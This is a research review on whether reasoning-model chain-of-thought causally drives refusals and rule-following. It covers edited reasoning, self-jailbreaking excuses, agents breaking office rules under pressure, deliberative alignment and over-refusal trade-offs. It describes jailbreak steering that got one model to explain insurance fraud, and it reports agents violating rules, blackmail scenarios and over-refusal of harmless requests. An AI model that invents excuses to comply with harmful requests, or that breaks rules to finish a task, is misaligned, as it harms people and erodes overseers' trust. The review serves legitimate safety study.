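Kortukov and colleagues have come closest, resampling ten times after each sentence and training probes on hidden states to predict the final behaviour. For refusal, the probes identified the more likely outcome with up to 91% accuracy, though this score again pools different prompts. Their steering method gives better evidence about individual runs. The model writes several candidates for its next sentence, and the software keeps the one the probe scores as most likely to lead to the desired behaviour. This changed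 the models' behaviour about as strongly as ordinary steering. All the candidates follow the same prompt, so the probe must pick up some differences between texts, and choosing among the model's own sentences must affect the outcome.

In chat models that don't reason before answering, probes can also distinguish refusals from compliances among responses to the same prompt. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) sampled 100 responses to one jailbreak and could often tell the two apart by the hidden states at the first ten tokens. In these models, though, those tokens are already part of the answer.

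The models that Kortukov and colleagues studied have 8 to 32 billion parameters, and much larger ones may behave differently. Researchers could run the full test on GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, but only the developers of closed models have the access needed to test them. Even with full access, researchers couldn't compare refusals with compliances on prompts where every run ends the same way, so they would still have to change the reasoning text themselves.

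## Whether edited reasoning shows what a model's own reasoning does

When researchers edit a model's reasoning text and the answer changes, they learn how the model responds to the edited text. They usually want to know how the unedited text affects the answer. The two effects can differ because a model may ignore an inserted sentence that would have affected its answer had it written the sentence itself, or follow one that it would never have written.

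### Four early tests

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, set out four tests that researchers still build on. They mainly tested a chat model with 175 billion parameters, which reasoned step by step because the prompt told it to. It answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and its reasoning averaged only four sentences.

| Test | What the researchers did to the text | What they wanted to rule out |
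|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut it after each sentence and asked for the answer | The model had already settled on the answer |
| Added mistakes | Put an error into one sentence and let the model continue | The model had already settled on the answer |
| Filler text | Replaced all of it with dots | Extra tokens help by allowing more computation, whatever they say |
| Paraphrase | Reworded the beginning and let the model continue | The exact wording carries information that readers can't see |

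In the first two tests, reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on grade-school science questions. One algebra problem required taking 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

Filler text didn't improve accuracy, and paraphrasing hardly changed it. Lanham and colleagues concluded that neither extra computation nor hidden information in the wording explained why reasoning helped. They didn't claim that passing all four tests would prove that the reasoning was faithful, because they had no independent way to see how the model reached its answers.

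Later work has weakened both conclusions. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) reports that Pfau and colleagues showed filler tokens can serve as steps in a hidden computation, so the result for this one model doesn't hold for all models. Paraphrasing also matters in reasoning models, as described below.

Researchers now also use filler text to test whether reasoning is faithful. Zaman and Srivastava replace the whole reasoning text with a single "..." and call the text faithful if the model's answer changes. They don't repeat the dots because they had found that repeated filler gives less reliable measurements. A text that led the model to a hinted answer without mentioning the hint could still count as faithful.

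### Models that repair the damage

If a model gives the same answer after an error is added to its reasoning, it may have ignored the error or found and fixed it. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited the reasoning of nine open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used mathematics, science and logic problems that every model had solved, and cut off each model's reasoning at five points between 10% and 90% of its length. They then made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, inserting a false fact, or replacing the latest step with a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model continued from each edited text eight times.

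In most conditions, the models still reached the right answer in at least five of the eight runs on nearly every problem. Larger models recovered more often, and early edits did more harm than late ones. Recovery often involved expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", and irrelevant or misleading insertions could make the reasoning more than 200% longer. Under the added-mistakes test, these recoveries would count as evidence that the models barely used their reasoning, even though they apparently used additional reasoning to undo the edits.

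Paraphrasing lowered accuracy, unlike in the earlier study. The paraphrasing model tended to remove expressions of doubt, which may have made the reasoning models less likely to check their work. The amount of new text may also have mattered, because the paraphrase replaced all the reasoning up to the chosen point, while the other edits changed only the latest step.

It's unclear how often models notice such errors. In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini put errors into reasoning by eleven Anthropic and OpenAI models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5. When asked whether a corrupted text contained an error, the models reported one in only 4.1% of trials with a hint and 1.5% without. But von Recum and colleagues report that, on a benchmark designed to test this, OpenAI's o3 located the first mistake in 64–92% of texts, depending on the task. Layout may explain part of the gap, since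 Saffarini found that labelling the steps "Step 1", "Step 2", etc. raised apparent detection above 95%.

### Sentences the model would not have written

Macar and colleagues tested whether off-policy edits understate the influence of reasoning text. In the blackmail scenario described earlier and a similar one about whistleblowing, they added sentences that might discourage the model, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concerns.

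The off-policy sentences came from the researchers, other models, and the same model's reasoning in other runs. For the on-policy sentences, the model wrote a batch of candidates for the next sentence, and the researchers kept those closest to the intended meaning. The effects of the off-policy sentences clustered near zero, while the on-policy ones had much larger effects and, for some intended meanings, cut blackmail or whistleblowing by up to 100%.

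Even sentences by the same model had little effect when they came from another context, so using the model's own words isn't enough. In the blackmail scenario, though, 62–65% of the off-policy sentences changed the plan in the text immediately around them, compared with 67% of the on-policy sentences. Since the final outcomes differed far more, the model may often have followed an inserted idea briefly and then returned to its earlier plan. The on-policy sentences may also have had more effect because they were more specific. A model that writes its own ethical objection may also name an alternative, such as emailing the board, and a similarity score could still match that sentence to a generic remark about ethics.

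Other researchers found almost the opposite when they edited the reasoning of three models, including DeepSeek-R1. They compared inserting fixed sentences at random points, about once per tenth of the text, with resampling whenever a listed word or phrase appeared. Random insertion generally worked best across five settings, one of which was also a blackmail scenario, and resampling was ineffective in all five.

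Macar and colleagues used resampling to add a chosen idea, while the other group used it to remove particular words, such as "leverage" and "pressure" in the blackmail setting. A model can express the same plan without those words, and Macar and colleagues had found that removed ideas often come back.

The two groups also inserted different kinds of text. The second group could repeat its message many times in one text, and some of its sentences stated a decision, such as "I will help with this request". Macar and colleagues measured the effect of adding a consideration at one point. Their off-policy sentences could therefore each have little effect, even if many blunt ones together can redirect a model. The second group also measured how often it got the behaviour it wanted, which is useful for studying steering but doesn't show what the model's own sentences normally do.

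At first, none of the second group's methods worked on DeepSeek-R1 for harmful requests, because the model refused almost immediately and left little reasoning to edit. The edits started working once the researchers also added steering text to the prompt. In one example, a user asked for advice on insurance fraud. The software replaced a refusal phrase with a promise to help, but the model went back to refusing. After a second replacement, the model described how to commit the fraud.

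The researchers also examined 30 failed attempts to make the model comply. In 83% of them, the software had missed a refusal because of how the refusal was worded. In the other 17%, the reasoning looked fully steered towards compliance, but the answer didn't follow it. In several of these cases, the task had already been carried out in the reasoning before the model refused in its answer.

### Following the stated answer

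Reasoning about a math problem often ends with a sentence like "The answer is 24." If a researcher corrupts the end of the reasoning and the model then gets the problem wrong, the model may have been relying on the last steps or just copying the number.

Garcia distinguished between these explanations using worked solutions to grade-school math problems. Qwen 2.5-3B answered 97% of the problems correctly when it read an intact solution. Corrupting the last third of the solution reduced accuracy to 21%, while corrupting the first or middle third did not lower it. Most of the drop depended on the sentence stating the answer. When Garcia removed only that sentence, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points, compared with 76 before.

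In another test, the reasoning was correct but the final sentence stated a wrong answer:

| Model | Gave the stated wrong answer | Gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 63% | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 98% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73% | 27% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 30% | 39% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48% | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 1% | 94% |

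Larger models were much less likely to follow the wrong answer, but the trend is weaker than it looks in the table because the models were not all tested on the same version of the test. On the version used for Qwen 2.5-32B, the 7B model followed the wrong answer 59% of the time, not 100%, which is still much more often than the 32B model did.

The position of the wrong answer also mattered. When Garcia moved it from the last step to a header above the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it only 2% of the time. Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong final answer 69% of the time when it had written the rest of the reasoning itself, about as often as with the prepared solutions, so the models weren't just reacting to unfamiliar text.

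The reasoning may still have been useful when the model wrote it. Garcia had Qwen 2.5-3B solve problems from scratch and stopped it after each step to ask for the answer. Accuracy was 2% after one step, 27% after three and 56% after the full text. The model seems to have worked out the answer as it wrote, then relied mainly on the stated result when it answered. Corrupting an early step in a finished solution would not show that writing the step had helped, because the step's result already appears later in the text.

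This problem affects the four early tests to different degrees. Lanham and colleagues noticed that their model nearly always stated its answer near the end of its reasoning, so they paraphrased only the beginning and let the model write the rest. They also let the model write the rest after they added a mistake. In the early answering test, however, cutting the last sentence can remove the stated answer along with any reasoning in that sentence.

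Garcia proposes three checks for studies that corrupt reasoning:

1. Confirm that the model does significantly better with the reasoning than with the question alone.
2. Record where the text states its answer, and repeat the test with that statement removed.
3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately.

The second check can introduce its own errors. Garcia first replaced the answer with a sentence about verifying the calculation, and Qwen 2.5-7B then put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers. A more neutral replacement removed most of this problem, but accuracy still fell well below its original level.

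### Noticing inserted text

A model might also treat inserted text differently because it can tell that someone else wrote it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) calls this ability prefill awareness. The researchers asked models to choose between harmless options, such as indie games and blockbuster games. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in all seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's turn, and later asked the model whether someone else had written any of its earlier text.

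Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9–35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never flagged its own text. It caught about 35% of insertions in the reasoning, for a balanced accuracy of 67.6% (the average of the share of insertions it caught and the share of untouched texts it correctly left unflagged). When asked in the most effective way, it caught 95%.

Opus 4.5 often detected the inserted argument or resisted it without doing both. It moved away from the argument in 48.6% of the reasoning trials, but in about half of those, or 25% of all trials, it did not identify the text as foreign when asked. In another 11% of all trials, it identified the text as foreign but followed it anyway.

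Rewriting the inserted reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models more likely to detect it but had little consistent effect on whether they resisted it. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text contradicted the model's usual preference. Matching a model's style may therefore make an edit harder to detect without making the model more likely to follow it.

These detection rates come from asking models directly. When Wang and colleagues just told models to continue an edited conversation, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever mentioned the edits. A model could notice an edit without mentioning it.

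A model can also use accidental clues to detect that text isn't its own. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that it hadn't written the messages, and removing the tags changed the results.

The reasoning trials are weaker still for closed models such as Claude, because the researchers couldn't write into the model's actual reasoning. They instead put the text between visible "thinking" tags at the start of its reply, and the model may treat such text differently from real reasoning. Even so, resistance to inserted text is likely to be a problem in experiments on refusal, where an inserted argument for helping with a crime conflicts with the model's training. If the model refuses anyway, the experiment can't show that reasoning it had written itself would also have failed to change its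 answer.

### Replacing hidden states instead of words

Researchers can also leave the words alone and replace the hidden states at the positions of the reasoning text, a method called activation patching. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, took replacement states from a run of the model on a prompt without reasoning. They measured how much this lowered the log-probability of a reference answer, $D_{\text{text}}$, and made the same kind of replacement at randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning, which gave $D_{\text{control}}$. At each layer, their mediation index is

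$$\text{index} = \frac{\max(0,\; D_{\text{text}} - D_{\text{control}})}{D_{\text{text}} + D_{\text{control}}}$$

If patching the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and the control lowers it by 0.2, the index is 0.5. The index is 0 when the control lowers the log-probability at least as much as patching does, or when both drops are negligible.

On 20 yes-or-no questions, the average index across layers was low in all eleven models. It was 0.123 in the highest-scoring model (a version of Microsoft's Phi), 0.001 in Qwen3-8B and exactly 0 in Qwen3-4B. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues interpret values near zero as a sign that a model may be bypassing its reasoning text.

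A model's early layers can copy information from the reasoning to later positions. Patching the reasoning in a later layer would then have no effect, even though the text had already influenced the answer. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which makes an average across layers hard to interpret. Reasoning that matters a lot in two of thirty-six layers would still get a low score.

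The prompts are a more serious problem. The models didn't write the reasoning for the yes-or-no questions. Instead, the prompts contained facts, sub-questions and evidence from the dataset, followed by "Let's think step by step" and the correct answer. If the researchers measured the answer's probability after the prompt had already given it, the model could have copied the answer, and the index would be low however useful the reasoning was. The published results for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are also identical in every column, which suggests a mistake.

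The index varied much more on mathematics problems, from 0 to 0.868 across 20 examples. But the model was DialoGPT-large, an older chatbot that wasn't trained to reason, and the text again came from the dataset. The largest model in the study, phi-4, has 14 billion parameters. These results give little reason to think that large reasoning models bypass text they wrote themselves. The study also didn't test refusal.

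### Testing refusal more reliably

For prompts that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, researchers can avoid most of these problems by having the model write the replacement text. Suppose its reasoning includes the sentence "this could help a stalker". They could resample from the start of that sentence, keep some continuations that raise the concern in other words and some that never raise it, and compare how often each group ends in refusal. The first group would show how much the outcome varies when the idea stays the same.

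They would also need to separate the reasons from the verdict. Reasoning about a harmful request often ends with a sentence such as "I must decline", which may work like the stated answer in a mathematics problem. Garcia crossed correct and corrupted reasoning with correct and wrong final answers. In Qwen 2.5-3B, corrupted reasoning with the correct answer led to 95% accuracy, while correct reasoning with a wrong answer led to only 40%. An equivalent test for refusal would pair arguments for and against helping with each verdict, and include versions with no verdict. Some of these combinations would be off-policy, so it would help to make the model answer immediately in some runs and let it continue reasoning in others. If the edit matters only when the model must answer immediately, the model is probably correcting the edit when it can continue reasoning.

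When a model always refuses a request, it may never write reasoning that favours helping, so researchers have to supply it. A change in the outcome is then more informative than no change. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, reasoning written under steering overturned about half of the model's refusals. The remaining refusals are harder to interpret, because the request alone may have made the model refuse, or the model may have rejected reasoning that it would not have written.

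## Whether writing down a harm or a rule stops the model from acting

A reasoning model can write that a request is harmful and then carry it out. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found this in open models given extra training on harmless mathematics, science or code problems. The models complied with fewer than 5% of the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT before that training and 60–95% after it. The researchers counted an answer as compliance if it gave even one useful detail, and they set the reasoning length at 500 tokens, so longer reasoning might have led to different results.

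When asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, the model s1.1-7B wrote that the request might come from a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the prompt suggested this. It then gave a plan. Yong and Bach call this *self-jailbreaking*, because the model makes the kind of excuse that users write to get around safety training. In other cases, the model wrote that the question might be hypothetical, or that the user might need the answer for a story or a class. The 1,000 training examples behind s1.1 contained none of the usual phrases for these excuses, like "maybe the user", so the model hadn't copied them from there.

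Excuses like these appeared before 20–60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. In more than 85% of these cases, the model had also written that the request was harmful or illegal. That percentage is less informative than it looks, because GPT-5, which identified the excuses, was told to count a sentence only if the answering model knew the request was harmful and found a reason to help anyway.

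Yong and Bach also asked the models directly whether the same prompts were safe, and the models labelled 95–99% of them unsafe. However, every prompt was harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, ran reasoning models on 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks. One classifier judged whether each answer was harmful, and a separate model judged whether the reasoning had identified a risk. Nearly 80% of the unsafe answers they analysed followed reasoning that had identified a risk. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 93.7%.

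For each of the five models with a breakdown, in more than half of these cases the model noted the danger, treated a disclaimer as enough to deal with it, and answered. In another 37–41%, it reinterpreted the request as innocent. So writing a sentence such as "this is harmful" may lead the model to add a caveat rather than refuse.

These percentages give the share of unsafe answers that came after the model recognised the harm, and that share can be high even when recognition strongly predicts refusal. Suppose a model gives 100 unsafe answers and recognises the harm in 80 of them, and refuses 100 times and recognises the harm in 99. It then refuses in 55% of the runs where it wrote about the harm (99 of 179) and in 5% of the runs where it didn't (1 of 21).

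### What the later sentences do

Yong and Bach explain self-jailbreaking with two directions in the model's hidden states, one for willingness to comply and one for how harmful the request seems. To find them, they gave 100 safety-related questions to the ordinary chat model underlying s1.1-7B, under opposing instructions. The instructions were to always help or always refuse for the compliance direction, and to call every request harmful or every request harmless for the harmfulness direction. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, which agrees with the earlier finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

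The extra training had changed the compliance signal before any reasoning began. At the last token of a harmful prompt, the signal was strongly positive in s1.1-7B and strongly negative in the original chat model. The signals changed again as the model wrote. In response to a request for a website promoting white supremacy, s1.1-7B first wrote that promoting hate is illegal in many places, then that the user might be curious, writing a story or studying extremism. Around these sentences, the harmfulness signal fell and the compliance signal rose, and the model ended with a step-by-step guide.

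To check that the excuses caused these shifts, Yong and Bach took 102 hand-checked reasoning texts and had the model rewrite the sentence containing the excuse until the excuse was gone. They kept everything before that sentence the same.

| Sentence | Change in compliance signal | Change in harmfulness signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten sentence without an excuse | −0.2 | +0.1 |

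The replacements were on-policy, which avoids the main problem with edited reasoning. But the table compares hidden states just after the sentence, not final answers, so it doesn't show how many harmful answers the rewriting would have prevented.

A steering test gives more direct evidence about the model's answers. Without steering, about 90% of s1.1-7B's answers after an excuse accurately outlined how to carry out the request. When the researchers steered the hidden states towards harmfulness immediately after the excuse, the model began refusing again, and it refused more often with stronger steering. In the website example, the model then wrote that someone might be planning illegal activities, and it refused.

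This shows that raising the harmfulness signal can restore refusal even late in the reasoning, but not that the model had become better at judging requests. The direction came partly from an instruction to treat every request as harmful, so raising the signal might also have made the model refuse harmless requests. Yong and Bach report no test of this.

Two results count against the possibility that the excuses were entirely post-hoc and that the rise in compliance before the reasoning had already settled the outcome. First, Yong and Bach cite a finding by Jiang and colleagues that reasoning models become substantially safer when they have to answer without reasoning. Second, when Yong and Bach copied s1.1-7B's excuses into the user's prompt, the original chat model and safety-trained models from other families complied with harmful requests too. The excuses therefore have an effect of their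 own, at least as part of a prompt.

### Rules that agents write down and break

Agents at work face rules more often than plainly harmful requests. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 office scenarios in which an agent can complete its task only by breaking a rule. In one, the agent has to send a payment that needs two signatures but has only one. The approvers are away, so the agent can either stop and report the problem or break the rule. The researchers ran 12 open models with the same rule placed either in an internal document or in the user's instructions, and with and without pressure to finish. Under pressure, the agent was instructed to keep going until the task was done, and the software sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped.

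| Where the rule appeared | Violations without pressure | Violations under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The averages combine two distinct groups of models. Without pressure, six models broke document rules in 50–66% of runs, and the other six did so in 0.5–6.2%.

In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. Lee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 read 358 runs, all from tasks where a model had followed the rule without pressure but broken it under pressure. In 87 of 98 violations of document rules (89%), the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before acting. For instance, Gemma 4 12B was handling a payment with a missing signature. It had a tool option meant only for payments that a bank had returned. It wrote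 down that condition and then used the option anyway.

The runs that stopped look much the same on this point, since 88% of them cited the rule or the missing approval. How much a written rule tells an observer depends on the ratio of these two percentages:

$$\frac{P(\text{violate} \mid \text{written})}{P(\text{stop} \mid \text{written})} = \frac{P(\text{written} \mid \text{violate})}{P(\text{written} \mid \text{stop})} \times \frac{P(\text{violate})}{P(\text{stop})}$$

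The ratio of 0.89 to 0.88 is about 1.01, so seeing the rule in an agent's reasoning would barely change the odds that the agent goes on to break it. This calculation is rough because the 89% counts agents that wrote down a document rule before acting, while the 88% counts reasons for stopping and includes rules that the user had stated.

Agents also weighed the rule against the task in writing more often when they broke the rule (75%) than when they stopped (61%). This may be partly because runs under pressure were much longer, which gave the agents more opportunity to do so.

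These results don't show that writing the rule has no effect, because no run removed the sentence stating it and let the agent continue. Without that sentence, the agents might have broken the rule even more often. The experiment does show that the source of the rule matters. In runs without pressure, agents in the same office broke the same rule about seven times as often when it came from a document. The user's goal was the most common justification, appearing in 83% of the violations that the judge read. Many agents seem to have recognised the rule and ranked it below the instruction to finish.

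*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) found something similar when the rule was in the system prompt. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant under an environmental regulation that favoured certified suppliers, which charged nearly twice as much. The assistant mentioned the regulation in 96% of the 6,743 violations. Okamoto and colleagues classified only violations, so there is no comparable figure for compliant runs. They also read the explanation in the assistant's reply, not its reasoning text, so the model may have chosen a supplier before it mentioned the rule.

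The experiments show how easily a model can come to treat a rule as one consideration among others. Gemini 3 Flash always followed the regulation when the prompt stated it as a plain requirement, but only 34% of the time when the prompt added that audits were unlikely and the fine was small.

A model can state a rule and then not follow it, even when nobody gains from breaking it. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) examined poker agents that wrote out their estimated chance of winning, the odds offered by the pot and the rule for choosing a move. In 33.4% of the errors analysed, the agent stated the correct rule and plausible numbers, then announced a move that didn't follow from them. In one hand, the agent estimated its chance of winning at 0.42, well above the roughly 0.22 at which the rule called for a raise, but it described its hand as marginal and didn't raise.

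Reasoning in text can also make agents much less likely to break a rule. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), agents had to respect locks on files. On files whose lock status had never changed, Qwen3-8B agents broke the rule in 12.8% of their attempts without reasoning and at most 0.4% with it. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 10.1% to at most 1.7%. These agents could choose which files to move, whereas the office agents had no permitted way to finish their task. So reasoning may help a model apply a rule it has no particular reason to break, but help less when the rule blocks its task.

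### Policies stated in a separate conversation

A model may also state a rule in one conversation and break it in another. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models to describe their policies on 45 categories of sensitive request. Mittal then gave the models 450 such requests, 9,000 reworded versions and some harmless prompts in new conversations. The consistency score is the share of responses that matched the stated policy, averaged over the categories.

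| Model | Categories it claimed always to refuse | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0.545 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0.294 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 0.245 |
| o4-mini | 20 | 0.800 |

The only reasoning model, o4-mini, was the most consistent, but the scoring favored it. Mittal left out the 13 categories in which o4-mini declined to describe its policy. Counting those against it would lower its score to 0.568. Mittal also counted a request as refused by o4-mini when the hosting service's filter blocked it before the model could answer.

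Some of the inconsistency comes from stated policies that were too strict. DeepSeek-V3.1's stated policy was to always refuse religious proselytising, but it later wrote a cheerful post promoting Hinduism. The mistake there was probably in the policy. Rewording explains much of the rest. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the original requests but only 23% of the reworded ones, which included misspelled and translated versions.

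The audit never included a model's stated policy in the input when it sent the requests, so it measures how well models describe their own behaviour and can't show whether stating a rule makes a model follow it. A simple extension would be to ask the model to state its policy and then send it the request in the same conversation, with a control group in which the model writes about something else first.

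### Putting the rule back into the reasoning

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tried adding reminders directly. They first trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow a constitution of five rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems.

After 60 steps of this training, models with the constitution answered 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the same model without it. By 120 steps, the two rates were nearly equal. A constitution without the rule against harm slowed the change about as much, so that rule didn't cause the early delay.

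By the end, the models trained on the constitution refused hardly more often than the model without that training, but they still discussed their rules more. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that their rules didn't apply, for instance because an improvised knife was "just a small weapon". The model without constitution training argued this way before 34% of its harmful answers, and often treated the request as an ordinary optimisation problem.

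Khursheed and colleagues then put the constitution back into the model's instructions and, separately, prefilled its reasoning with a reminder of it. Neither change brought harmful answers close to their level before the reinforcement learning. These tests provide more direct evidence than the office scenarios because the researchers added the rule themselves and observed the effect. However, the model didn't write the prefilled reminder, which may have less effect than one it writes itself. The models had also just been rewarded for breaking the rule, which makes this an unusually hard case. Khursheed and colleagues nevertheless suggest that conflicting rewards could have contributed to real incidents, such as the one in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face's servers after noting in their reasoning that this was out of scope.

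In models without such training, the effect of added reminders varies widely. Ri and colleagues tested a method called PSR, which interrupts the reasoning at regular intervals for the model to reflect on safety. Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of harmful requests with or without it. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, compliance fell from 70.6% to 38.0%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 21.2% to 43.5%. SafeRemind, which inserts a safety reminder at moments when the model seems about to settle on an answer, had similar effects on Olmo and lowered Qwen3-8B's compliance by only 6 points. (Whether a reminder can backfire by mentioning the forbidden thing is a separate question.)

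### Training a model to act on the rule

Instead of inserting a rule each time, developers can train a model to recall the rule and act on it. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the best-known method, *deliberative alignment*, in 2024. As Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, describe it, the procedure has five steps:

1. Collect harmful and harmless prompts, and label each with the safety policy that applies to it.
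2. Give a reasoning model the prompt and the policy, and have it write reasoning that applies the policy, followed by an answer.
3. Delete the policy from the input and keep the prompt, the reasoning and the answer.
4. Discard poor examples using a second model's scores, and train the target model on the rest.
5. Often, train it further with reinforcement learning.

The training prompts don't include the policy, so the target model has to learn to produce the relevant parts itself. In principle, this links the model's reasoning to its decision to refuse, because in the training examples a statement that a policy forbids the request leads to a refusal.

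Yong and Bach found that a very small amount of such data can greatly reduce a model's compliance with harmful requests. They took 50 examples from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 requests paired with reasoning about safety policies, and mixed them into the 1,000 problems used to train s1.1-7B. One STAR-1 example pairs a request from someone who wants to hire a hacker with reasoning that cites a policy's section on criminal behaviour and ends in a refusal. After retraining on the mixture, the model complied with 4.9% of StrongREJECT requests, down from 80.2%, and 19.7% of WildJailbreak requests, down from 90.7%. It did about as well as before on mathematics and science. A Llama model improved by similar amounts.

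The retrained model still wrote excuses in about 37% of the runs that ended safely. For example, it might write that the user could be a student and then refuse anyway. The excuses therefore led to compliance much less often. Yong and Bach attribute this to a lower compliance signal, which suggests that the training may have made the model less likely to help in general, without making its refusals depend on the policy it recites. Researchers could test this by deleting the sentences about policy from the retrained model's reasoning and checking whether it still refuses.

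Pathmanathan and Huang found that students trained this way keep some of their old behaviour. They used seven reasoning models as teachers and six chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters as students. The students learned to write safety reasoning but still gave some unsafe answers, often after reasoning that looked competent. When they sampled eight responses to each prompt, many prompts that had produced an unsafe answer produced safe ones more than half the time.

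They traced the unsafe answers to the student's original model by comparing hidden states at the last token of the response:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{h_{\text{trained}} \cdot h_{\text{original}}}{\lVert h_{\text{trained}} \rVert \, \lVert h_{\text{original}} \rVert}$$

Unsafe responses tended to have higher similarity, meaning the trained model represented them much as the original model would. Picking the least similar of eight responses lowered the rate of harmful answers by 28–35% on average across three benchmarks. The result may not carry over to the systems OpenAI designed the method for, because the student models in this study were small and imitated other models, whereas Guan and colleagues had a model learn from its own reasoning.

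### The cost in harmless requests

A model can reach a 95% refusal rate on harmful requests by becoming more suspicious of everything. Yong and Bach don't report how their retrained models treated harmless requests, but Ri and colleagues tested STAR-1 on both kinds:

| Model | Complied with harmful requests, before and after | Refused harmless requests, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 41.0% | 6.0% → 45.5% |
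| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 39.2% | 21.2% → 49.8% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 35.8% | 38.5% → 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 71.7% | 44.9% → 14.8% |

After the training, Qwen3-8B refused 59% of harmful requests, up from 13%, and 46% of harmless ones, up from 6%. The gap grew from about 7 points to 13, but most of the change was a general increase in refusal. If the training had taught the model to recognise which requests a policy forbids, its refusal rate for harmless requests should have stayed low. GPT-OSS-20B instead became more compliant with both kinds of request, possibly because imitating another model's reasoning weakened the safety training OpenAI had already given it.

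Five other training methods did no better overall. ThinkSafe, which trains a model on safety reasoning the model wrote itself, cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests to 30.9% but raised its refusals of harmless ones to 44.6%. R1-ACT is the most relevant method here because it trains models to write an explicit assessment of harm before they continue. It increased refusals of harmless requests in all four models and compliance with harmful ones in three of them.

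To check whether the training gave the reasoning text more influence, Ri and colleagues counted changes of stance, as they had for the untrained models. Methods that use a model's own reasoning, such as ThinkSafe, reduced both the changes that affected the answer and those that didn't. STAR-1 and SafeKey, which use reasoning from elsewhere, reduced the total but left the number that affected the answer about the same, so a given change of stance became more likely to affect the answer. The signal of refusal at the first reasoning token also became weaker.

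These tests used the same deliberately difficult prompts as the tests of the untrained models, so they show the trade-off at its worst, and it would probably be milder on ordinary requests. *SIGMA* (2026) reports a better balance. It trains models on dilemmas generated from a written specification and rewards answers for following the specification and meeting criteria written for each dilemma. Although trained only on single exchanges, the models behaved more safely in longer agent tasks than models trained with deliberative alignment. They also refused few of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming wording, such as how to kill a Python process. Ri and colleagues' harmless prompts are probably harder, since GPT-OSS-20B refused 45% of them before any extra training. Testing *SIGMA*'s models on those prompts would show whether they can tell harmless requests from harmful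 ones.

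## Whether mentioning a forbidden thing makes it more likely

A safety reminder could backfire, because a model has to represent something in some form to avoid it, and that might make the thing more likely to appear. If a model writes "I must not explain how to make a bomb", the word "bomb" becomes part of the text that shapes everything it writes next.

The worry comes from psychology. In 1987, Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people not to think of a white bear, but they kept thinking of it. Later, those who had tried to suppress the thought had it more often than people who had been free to think of the bear from the start. Psychologists call this *ironic rebound*. A common explanation is that people have to keep checking for the forbidden thought, which brings it to mind, and that they suppress it less well when distracted.

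Language models seem to represent what they try to avoid. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told models to write a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". When models were told not to think about the word, it showed up less strongly in their hidden states than when they were told to think about it, but still more strongly than usual. This stronger representation alone doesn't make a model more likely to use the word.

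### What happens after "do not mention sheep"

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for rebound in nine open models with up to 20 billion parameters. A typical prompt asked for a text about farm animals, added "Do not mention sheep", and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of filler. The researchers then measured the probability that the next token would be the forbidden word. They compared it with the word's average probability after the longest fillers, where they assumed the instruction had mostly worn off:

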